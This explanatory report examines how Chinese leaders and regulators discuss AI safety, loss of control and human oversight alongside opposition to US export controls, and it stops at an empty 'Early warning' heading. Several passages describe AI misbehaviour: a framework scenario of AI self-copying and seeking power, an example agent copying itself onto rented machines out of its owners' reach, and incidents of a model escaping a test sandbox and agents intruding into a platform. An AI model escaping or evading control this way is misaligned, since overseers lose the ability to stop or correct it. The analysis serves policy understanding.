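# How China presents AI safety and human control while opposing US limits on access to AI models

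## Background: AI models, export controls and who speaks for China

Chinese leaders often say together that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay safe and under human control and that no country should use national security as an excuse to keep the technology from others. The second point is a complaint about the United States, which limits sales of advanced chips to China and has begun to limit access to AI models too. China has also been considering limits of its own.

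Both governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a medical paper and draft a letter. A model that helps a bank find security flaws in its own software can also help a thief find them, and both sides base much of their security argument on this risk.

### What a government can restrict

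A government that wants to keep someone from getting access to a frontier model can restrict the chips that train and run it, the model itself, or its use over the internet.

Chips are the easiest to picture because they are physical goods that cross borders. Developers train a frontier model on very large numbers of specialised processors and then need more of them to serve customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent progress partly to the computing power used in a model's initial training and partly to letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. A chip shortage therefore hampers a country's developers at both stages.

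An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release advanced AI, describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. A hospital, for example, can install an open-weight model on its own servers and summarise patient records without sending them to an outside company. The developer cannot see how the hospital uses the model or take it back.

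*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with spreading power more widely and making safety research easier. But users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a serious risk assessment has to cover what the model could do after deliberate tampering. The paper also says the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. A restriction on weights has little effect unless it is imposed before publication, and even then it may delay access to similar capabilities by only months.

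Most people use a model without having its weights, either through a website or an app or by connecting their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). With API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can see the requests, refuse some of them and close an account, which makes this the only form of access a company can withdraw after granting it.

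A developer can still copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. For example, a start-up could send a leading model a hundred thousand mathematics problems and train its own smaller model on the worked solutions, making it better at mathematics. The US company Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to copy its Claude models this way, for the benefit of competitors in what it calls "authoritarian countries".

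### Exports that cross a border, and exports that do not

An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before specified goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. For example, a US maker of thermal-imaging cameras can sell one to a fire brigade in Ohio without a licence, but it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send certain models abroad. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

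US law also treats some transfers within the United States as exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person who is in the country. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide to the rule, says these transfers commonly occur in research laboratories and with visiting researchers. If a professor shows a visiting foreign student the controlled design of a sensor, the law treats this as an export to the student's country of nationality, as the Bureau explains. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected status.

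The US export regulation *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* covers the release of "technology" and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines run. Someone who uses a model through an API ordinarily receives only its answers, not its source code or weights. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless applied export controls to two Anthropic models that people could use only in this way. The restriction covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad.

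According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model and came out on the same day, 9 June 2026, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and redirected requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or apparent distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 did not have the cybersecurity blocks, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic ran in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity tasks.

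### Who speaks for China

China's state and its ruling Communist Party each have their own organisations. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, uses organisation charts to explain that ministries write nearly all the rules, but the Party bodies above or inside them hold the real political power. Xi Jinping leads the Party, with the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee below him. Sheehan also warns that outsiders see little of the turf wars between agencies and that parts of any such chart are informed speculation.

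The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and AI services, and has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs, which puts it close to the top leadership. For most of its involvement with AI, the CAC focused mainly on political content in model outputs. According to Sheehan, its interests broadened in roughly the past two years to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control.

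After ChatGPT's debut alarmed Chinese leaders about how far China was behind the United States, they apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the government. No one announced this role, and it is unclear how well the arrangement works. Since mid-2023, though, the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations.

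Foreigners hear most from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which leads AI diplomacy, and the Ministry of Commerce, which handles export controls. Neither can make commitments for the rest of the system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a study of the agencies on both sides of the planned US–China talks on AI, judges that the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. The commerce ministry has real powers, but the NDRC and other higher-ranking bodies can intervene in sensitive cases. Foreign ministry statements condemning American limits are therefore a good guide to China's official position, but the ministry's promises about what Chinese laboratories will do are less reliable until a stronger agency backs them.

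The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, says less in public. Sheehan lists it among the bodies involved in testing models for cyber vulnerabilities, and Asia Society counts it among the agencies with strong cyber expertise.

### Which texts count

These bodies publish many documents, and English-language coverage tends to call all of them "Chinese policy". China's statute on lawmaking, available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), ranks the Constitution above laws, laws above the regulations of the State Council (the cabinet), and those regulations above the rules of individual departments. Everything in the lower half of the following table falls outside this hierarchy.

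| Type of text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the Constitution ranks higher |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, by an order that the premier signs | Binding; may not contradict a law |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or a body such as the CAC, by an order that its head signs | Binding within the department's field |
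| Notice, opinion or circular | State Council or a department | No force of law of its own |
| Technical standard or framework | Standards bodies, often under a regulator | Mostly voluntary on paper; regulators use standards to put their rules into practice |
| Leader's speech | Xi or another senior leader | No legal force; sets the direction for the agencies |
| Commentary | Party journals and newspapers | No legal force; weight depends on who stands behind it |

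The title of a Chinese legal text is a poor guide to its rank. Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) notes that a text called "measures" or "provisions" may come from the State Council or from a single ministry, and recommends checking the order that issued it and who signed that order. A text without such an order is probably only a "regulatory document", a class that includes notices and opinions.

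A departmental rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies unless it has a basis in a law or a State Council act. When a matter falls to two or more departments, they must either issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation, which helps explain why Chinese AI rules have so many signatories.

Higher-ranking documents are not always more detailed. In 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, which is near the top of the table. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says the article directs the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention but sets out no detailed duties for companies. In September 2025 a standards committee and a cybersecurity centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. It ranks far lower but contains a long catalogue of risks, which Sheehan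 says is now the plan for batches of new technical standards.

A speech by Xi does not oblige companies to do anything, but every agency in the table will read it for instructions. Xi also speaks at the Politburo's occasional study sessions, where an outside academic or a government expert leads a discussion. *Original Source: People's Daily*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the choice of topic as an important signal of what the leadership cares about. Outsiders see only summaries of what Xi says at these sessions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, gave this as one reason Xi's public speech on AI in July 2026 was so significant.

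The authority of a Chinese commentary depends on the institution behind it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks sources using the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, and the scholar Michael Swaine. An editorial in the *People's Daily* is highly authoritative because the paper represents the Party's Central Committee. Articles in the same paper under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", rank lower. Swaine first called them quasi-authoritative, then downgraded them to the higher grade of non-authoritative source. They nonetheless regularly carry criticism of Washington, and in 2025 the Lowy Institute found them quoting American experts against American tariffs. An essay under a scholar's own name carries less weight than commentary that a committee has produced or approved, which matters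 when reading articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal.

The *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid that the *People's Daily* owns and foreign reporters like to quote, ranks lowest. Miller considered nothing in it authoritative in any meaningful sense. But Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, told The China Project that such papers still show the limits of acceptable debate, and that when an article later disappears, its author evidently went too far.

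### One word for safety and security

A translation may mislead readers even when they have found the right document. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them.

Safety and security are different problems in engineering. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) borrows a distinction between them: safety concerns whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security concerns whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then installs a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. The attack is a security problem, but it invalidates the safety claim. Zhao argues that if the review documents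 call both kinds of problem 安全, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask who could tamper with the updates.

Chinese usually uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security", a distinction that has become political in English. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and crime. The change made news in English, but the usual Chinese word for the key term stayed the same. Conversely, an English version of a Chinese text may promise "safe and secure" AI where the original says only 安全. Sheehan keeps both meanings by writing of China's "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

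The word is also used well beyond engineering. "National security" is 国家安全, and "political security" is 政治安全. One *People's Daily* series, translated by CSIS, ties political security to the "life and death of the Party and country". A Chinese official can therefore use the same noun when discussing runaway AI, stolen data and the survival of the Party. Zhao wants engineers to adopt a separate word for security, 安保 (*anbao*), but accepts that existing laws and standards will keep their names. Readers of official texts on AI have to infer the meaning from context, which sometimes leaves it unclear.

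## How Chinese leaders and official documents describe AI risk

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance at the annual event. In a single paragraph of his speech, he both called for human control and complained about American limits. Much of the wording was older. Some of it came from closed meetings of the Party leadership, and some closely resembles a list of risks that Chinese regulators first published two years earlier.

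### The paragraph on control

In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi says countries should develop AI openly, keep it under control, respect the differences between civilisations and work together on global rules.

Xi begins the paragraph on control by saying he wants AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". He then asks governments to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks", roughly those in the technology itself and those that come from its use in society. He calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. If, for example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) at a power company started sending unrequested commands to a substation, monitoring should detect the commands, an early warning should reach other companies that run the same agent, and an emergency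 plan should specify who may shut it down. The aim, in Xi's words, is to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Xi then said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He didn't name a country, but this is China's standard complaint about US technology restrictions.

The shift between the two halves of the paragraph is less abrupt in Chinese because both use 安全, a word that covers both safety and security and occurs five times in the paragraph. The Chinese can be read as a single argument that AI needs 安全 and that a country pursuing only its own 安全 weakens everyone else's. The official English version uses "secure" and "security" here but never "safety", so the connection is harder to see.

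In either language, Xi gave no test for telling a justified security restriction from an overstretched one. A government that fears AI-assisted attacks on its power grid could reply that limiting access to the most dangerous models is the kind of precaution he asked for one sentence earlier.

### How the Chinese and English texts differ

A bilingual edition of the speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), prints the Chinese and English paragraph by paragraph. The two versions mostly match, but in one important place the English sounds more focused on safety. Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The English version reads that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which leaves out the equal weighting. The same passage compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and it does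 not call for slowing AI down in either language.

The English phrase "safe, secure and controllable" is also a loose translation. The Chinese phrase lists 安全 (safe or secure), 可靠 (reliable) and 可控 (controllable). The English omits "reliable", and an engineer would notice the omission because reliability is a separate property. A medical model that gives a different diagnosis each time a doctor enters the same symptoms is unreliable, even if the hospital can switch it off at any time.

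Near the end of the speech, Xi spoke of loss of control (失控), the risk that an AI system acts beyond effective human oversight. In the English version, he calls on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve the measures against losing control. The English version mentions both the speed of AI and the safeguards, but omits the point that the need for safeguards grows with the speed.

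The Chinese text also suggests that regulators can go too far. It says they must precisely judge the 尺度, a measure or yardstick, which they can overshoot or fall short of. The English version renders this as a call for "precise and effective" oversight.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves out the warning about loss of control. It repeats almost word for word the call for human control and the national security complaint about other countries. The summary is much shorter than the speech and omits other sentences too, so the ministry may have cut the warning for length.

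### Where the wording came from

Xi raised his system of monitoring, warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session on AI that he chaired on 25 April 2025, more than a year before he presented it in Shanghai. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The session was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018, according to the translator's notes to the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In the official summary, which also appears in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi says AI brings unprecedented risks and unprecedented opportunities, but the summary does not name any of the risks. Most of it is about chips, basic research, data, talent and industrial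 policy.

On 30 January 2026, the Politburo held a study session on "future industries" such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* contains the official summary, in which Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". The Party journal *Qiushi* later published the full Chinese text of the speech in its eleventh issue of the year, as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). In his fifth and last point, Xi told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology out of control (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data. He had therefore used the word 失控 ("out of control") with the Politburo months before Shanghai, but the summary left it out.

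| Text | Subject | What Xi asks for | Risks he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, official summary | AI | Laws, ethical standards, monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | None |
| January 2026, official summary | Future industries | "Scientific and effective" regulation | None ("related risks") |
| January 2026, full speech | Future industries | Monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | Technology out of control, breakdowns in ethics, misuse of data |
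| July 2026, full speech | AI | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Inherent and secondary risks, abuse and malicious use, loss of control |

In January Xi was talking about new technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identifies the Shanghai speech as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. The speech was also public, and foreign heads of government attended.

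Three phrases from the July paragraph do not appear in the earlier texts: "inherent and secondary risks", the demand that AI always remain under human control, and the opposition to overstretching national security. The foreign audience probably explains the last. It also explains a change of verb. In the two Politburo speeches, Xi told officials to build (构建) a warning system. In Shanghai, he spoke of promoting the building of one (推动构建) because he was addressing governments he does not command. The English wording, "put in place", does not show this difference.

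### The regulators' catalogue of risks

Xi did not explain what he meant by inherent and secondary risks. Two days before he spoke, Zhang Xiaoru, a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, used the same terms in a survey of AI governance. Zhang's examples of inherent risks were "hallucination", when a model states something false as if it were true, such as an invented court case, and the "black box" problem, which means that nobody can fully trace how a model reached its answer. They did not include an AI system escaping its developers' control. The secondary risks were laws that lag behind the technology, and misuse and manipulation.

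The regulators' AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, covers much more. A few weeks earlier, Sheehan (2024) had observed that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

The 2024 edition divides AI risks into two groups. Inherent risks lie in models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. Application risks arise when people use AI, and they affect cyberspace, the physical world, ethics, and what people believe. The September 2025 edition adds a third group, derivative risks, which covers the wider effects of AI use on society. The Chinese word for "derivative", 衍生, is the word Xi's translators rendered as "secondary", so his wording in Shanghai seems to follow the regulators' categories.

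Both editions include a scenario in which AI competes with humans for power. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises it. The 2024 edition states that a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks external power cannot be ruled out. For example, an agent with a task that takes weeks might rent extra computing power to finish sooner, then copy itself onto the rented machines so that a fault at head office would not interrupt the work. Its owners could then no longer stop it by switching off the machines at head office. Neither renting computing power nor self-copying requires self-awareness, which is the most speculative part of the scenario.

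The 2024 edition lists this scenario under ethics, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order, rather than among the inherent risks. That makes it unsafe to assume that "inherent" in Xi's speech refers to rogue AI.

The 2025 edition describes a more abrupt course of events, in which AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and only then gather resources, replicate and seek power. This matters for the kind of warning system that Xi wants, because regulators who test each new model have a fair chance of anticipating a dangerous one if abilities grow gradually, but the warning may come too late if a model can leap between tests.

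The new edition also adds a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary that the CAC later published on its website said the principle is meant to guard against a loss of control that threatens human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

The framework imposes no legal duties, and "cannot be ruled out" is about the weakest claim it could have made. But a year later, it sharpened the scenario rather than dropping it as science fiction.

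### Two essays in *Qiushi*

In July and November 2026 *Qiushi* published two essays on the dangers of AI, both under pen names, and they describe quite different dangers.

The July essay, Wen Ping's *Let Technology Forever Be a Tool of Humans* (2026), came out just before Xi's Shanghai speech. The translation is dated 15 July, and Arcesati places the essay a day before the speech. Wen Ping worries that people will give up their judgement and submit to algorithms. Workers may become appendages who label data and tune processes, and people may come to see a friend as a "user profile" and a friendship as a ratio of input to output. The more serious danger, according to the essay, is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question the decision. For example, an app might cut a courier's orders after a slow week without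 giving him an explanation or anyone to complain to.

Wen Ping draws on Marx, who saw machines as an extension of human powers that should never dominate people, and on Confucius, who taught that a gentleman is not a utensil. Wen Ping blames "Western instrumental rationalism" and proposes laws, ethics reviews, accountable companies and better public understanding of AI as remedies. Wen Ping does not use the word 失控 ("loss of control") or discuss the state's own use of opaque algorithms to judge people, although the argument would apply equally there.

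The second essay, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, appeared on 16 November. Qing Yuan first argues that AI is difficult to govern because it keeps changing, writing that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional assessments cannot predict the limits of their abilities. The essay then lists dangers that cross borders: forged recordings of political leaders, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military command systems that leave less time to decide, so that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

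In the passage that attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. In English-language debates, the term means that each generation of AI builds a more capable successor, and progress soon becomes too fast for the people in charge to keep up.

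*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The context at least slightly favours the stronger meaning, because Qing Yuan had already described AI as a technology that iterates on itself.

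Sheehan's judgement about the outlet seems sound. The CAC's website had carried a warning about human survival earlier, but that was an expert's commentary on a voluntary framework, and *Qiushi* speaks to the whole Party. The journal did not back away from the passage either. On 27 November its website reprinted it unchanged in an extract called *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*

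Qing Yuan gives no example of a model that shows signs of escaping, but examples existed by then. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in which the British AI Security Institute was examining it. The Straits Times also mentions a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The systems in both incidents got past particular barriers, but neither incident involved an AI pursuing long-term goals of its own. They therefore support the part of Qing Yuan's warning about escape much better than the part about survival.

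The proposed remedies are surprisingly mild for a threat of this size. A companion extract, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable Global AI Governance System*, recommends sharing safety tools, setting red lines (without specifying them) and letting each country choose its own model of regulation. It says governments should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because broad agreement is out of reach for now. A joint flood-warning system might well build trust between two governments, but it would not show either of them whether the other's newest model can copy itself.

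Qing Yuan links human control to opposition to American limits, which Xi had not done. The essay argues that "certain countries" treat everything about AI as a security matter and impose one round of export controls after another, which destroys trust between the major powers and holds up their work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Since no country can manage the risks alone, it concludes, the controls leave everyone less safe. The argument is coherent, but the essay gives no evidence for its assumption that the powers would be cooperating on these things without the controls.

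### What "control" can mean

Wen Ping and Qing Yuan both want humans to stay in control of AI, but they mean different things by control. The official vocabulary allows different meanings. Arcesati notes that the term "controllability" (可控) has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

The summary of the April 2025 study session uses "controllable" in two senses. Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he also wanted chips and basic software to be 自主可控, which CSET's translation of the Xinhua text renders as "autonomously controllable". The second use means that no foreign government can cut off China's supply.

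A city government might use a Chinese model running on Chinese chips to manage welfare payments. The model would be controllable in the sense of 自主可控, because no foreign supplier could switch it off, and it would be under political control if it refused every politically sensitive question. It might still delete half the payment records while trying to free up storage. The CAC and other agencies seem to have had something close to this in mind in May 2026, when their guidelines on AI agents listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Even if the model worked perfectly, officials might get used to approving its recommendations without reading them, which is what Wen Ping fears.

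A foreign government therefore learns little from a promise of "controllable" AI until it knows which of these failures the speaker means. The term 失控 ("loss of control") is narrower because it describes something that has gone wrong with a system, not a quality that a censor or a purchasing department might want. But it can still refer to anything from a badly behaved AI office assistant to the end of humanity.

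### Alarm, reputation or stability

The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagree about why Xi gave the subject so much more prominence in 2026.

Arcesati thinks Xi's reference to inherent risks could mean that he worries about design flaws in models and unpredictable behaviour. But neither the speech nor other signals clearly show that China's leaders fear misalignment in AI safety researchers' sense, where a capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend. She thinks the July *Qiushi* essay points to a broader idea of human control that includes human judgement and power in a society full of AI.

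Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, puts more weight on China's reputation. Leaders used to mention safety at the end of a speech, if at all. While Chinese models lagged behind, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought rules for applications were enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China has to show that it shares others' worries if it wants to lead. Lu cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose more than 200 signatories include prominent researchers and former heads of state. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

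Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks Xi's support for AI development goes together with his concern for stability. She notes that he reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI despite safety worries, and she sees a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also expects tighter regulation in China.

Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have generally been stronger at home than in front of foreigners, which counts against Lu's reading that they are mainly meant for foreigners. Regulators wrote the scenario of power-seeking AI into the framework in 2024, well before Xi's speech. Xi raised the risk of technology getting out of control at a closed Politburo meeting, and the published summary omitted it. The Foreign Ministry cut the mention of losing control from its English summary of the Shanghai speech, and the strongest warning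 appeared in Chinese, in a journal for Party members. Some facts favour Lu's reading. Xi chose an international audience for his first known warning about losing control of AI, and Qing Yuan's essay came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Concern for China's reputation may explain the timing and volume of the warnings, but it does not explain where the idea came from.

The wish for stability explains a good deal more. It fits Xi's January remarks, which listed loss of control alongside breakdowns in ethics and misuse of data, and it fits the July essay. It also fits the concerns of the security services. On 13 September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen was describing a powerful tool in foreign hands, which would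 be dangerous even if it obeyed its users perfectly. But a government that cared only about order and censorship would have little reason to keep writing about AI that leaps in intelligence and copies itself, so someone in the system takes that possibility seriously.

Two facts weaken the case that Chinese leaders are deeply alarmed about AI. Lu points out that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. None of the leadership texts calls for slower development. Slowing down can be discussed publicly, though. In February 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the subheading "Better slow than sorry". But Zeng is a scientist and does not make policy.

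Chinese companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI that would drive an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. He has the impression that these companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expected an intelligence explosion soon, they would presumably raise the issue with these companies.

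The most plausible reading is that officials are worried about losing control of AI, that this worry originated in China, and that they still give it lower priority than growth and political stability. Arcesati suggests watching whether signals like the Shanghai speech lead to faster technical research on safety or only to tighter regulation of the industry. Schaefer expects tighter regulation first, in the form of more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

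## China's laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI

Chinese regulators already test many AI services before the public can use them, though they mostly check the content of the answers. Laws and regulations are the furthest along of the four things Xi asked for in Shanghai. The other three, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, depend mainly on general cybersecurity law, a national emergency plan that mentions AI once, and voluntary guidance for companies.

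Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response all appear in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The framework is the third edition of the regulators' catalogue of risks. TC260 worked on it with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presented it as a document of "the Chinese government", but like the earlier editions, it creates no legal duties.

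The framework repeats Xi's formula under the principle of preventing loss of control. It also calls innovation the first priority. Its list of AI's inherent 安全 (safety and security) risks includes both poisoned training data and other countries' export controls, because these controls can cut off chips, software and services.

### The binding rules

The most important binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a departmental rule that the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information and keep the output in line with "core socialist values", which rules out content such as calls to overthrow the state. The measures do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to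 the public.

A service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. This covers almost any public chatbot. The authorities test the model and can hold up the application, so filing works more like a licence than a notification. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model usually goes through a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

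The tests follow a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, describes the document's focus as domestic concerns such as forbidden content. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group consists of violations of core socialist values. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops developers from passing by making the model refuse any question related to politics.

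In 2025 a national standard replaced this document. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it will struggle to get its service filed. According to AI Safety in China, the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security kept the drafts' focus on current harms rather than new risks from frontier models.

The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year. Its enforcement also deals mostly with content and harm to consumers. The first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse targeted, among other things, apps that "undress" people in photographs. The CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in that stage and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of illegal content.

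The labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label on AI-generated material. One is visible or audible to the user, such as a line of text on a picture. The other is in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and warn readers when they find it, or when they suspect that a post without one is AI-generated. The CAC and three other agencies issued the rules in a low-ranking notice, but the rules bind companies because they spell out duties in earlier departmental rules and come with a mandatory national standard.

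By contrast, the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 as Article 20, has high legal rank but, as AI Safety in China also concludes, creates no new obligations for developers. The law's older, general duties matter more in practice. Anyone who operates a network must monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, prepare an emergency plan and report security incidents. A company that runs an AI service is a network operator, just as a bank or an online shop is. Much of China's binding law on AI failures therefore comes from provisions that lawmakers wrote with hacking and server failures in mind.

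### Monitoring machines and monitoring people

Xi's phrase for technical monitoring is 技术监测. The word 监测 (*jiance*) is also used for monitoring earthquakes and air quality, but translators sometimes translate it as "surveillance", which suggests watching people. Chinese AI rules call for both technical monitoring and watching people.

An AI provider can use the same logs to monitor its system for faults and to monitor the people who use it. To catch faults, it might record every tool an agent uses and raise an alarm when the agent logs in to an unfamiliar account. It might also record that a user asked a chatbot how to organise a protest, and pass on the user's name.

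The 2023 measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal purposes, the provider must warn the user or cut off access, keep the records and report the misuse. These duties cover fraud and malware as well as political speech that Chinese law forbids.

In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents, which Geopolitechs translates into English in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The guidelines call for agent behaviour to comply with "mainstream societal values" and recommend drawing on institutions with experience in reviewing content. Geopolitechs notes that they also promote agents as tools of government, including for "public opinion guidance" and risk warnings. A city could follow the guidelines by using agents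 to detect both faulty agents and public discontent.

Critics argue that this emphasis on content leaves too little attention for the dangers Xi named. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive topics, not on catastrophic misuse or AI that escapes effective control. It also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. These problems compound each other, because a laboratory that tests only for what the regulator checks will become very good at avoiding forbidden subjects but may learn little about other dangerous behavior, such as what its model does with a stolen password.

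China's official reply is that each country may choose its own rules. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan notes that the CAC's July 2026 initiative on the global governance of agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", and that Xi called for protecting the diversity of civilisations. She doubts that such documents will convince anyone that Beijing would put diversity ahead of its own political preferences. The reply also leaves part of the criticism unanswered, because it defends China's right to censor chatbots without showing that censoring them makes anyone safer.

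Still, content control and safety partly overlap. For example, TC260's guide to AI emergencies classifies a model's sharing of hacking techniques as a content incident. A filter that blocks a banned slogan can also block instructions for attacking a water plant. Such a filter is much less useful against an agent that breaks rules through its actions, because every sentence the agent writes may be acceptable.

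### Early warning

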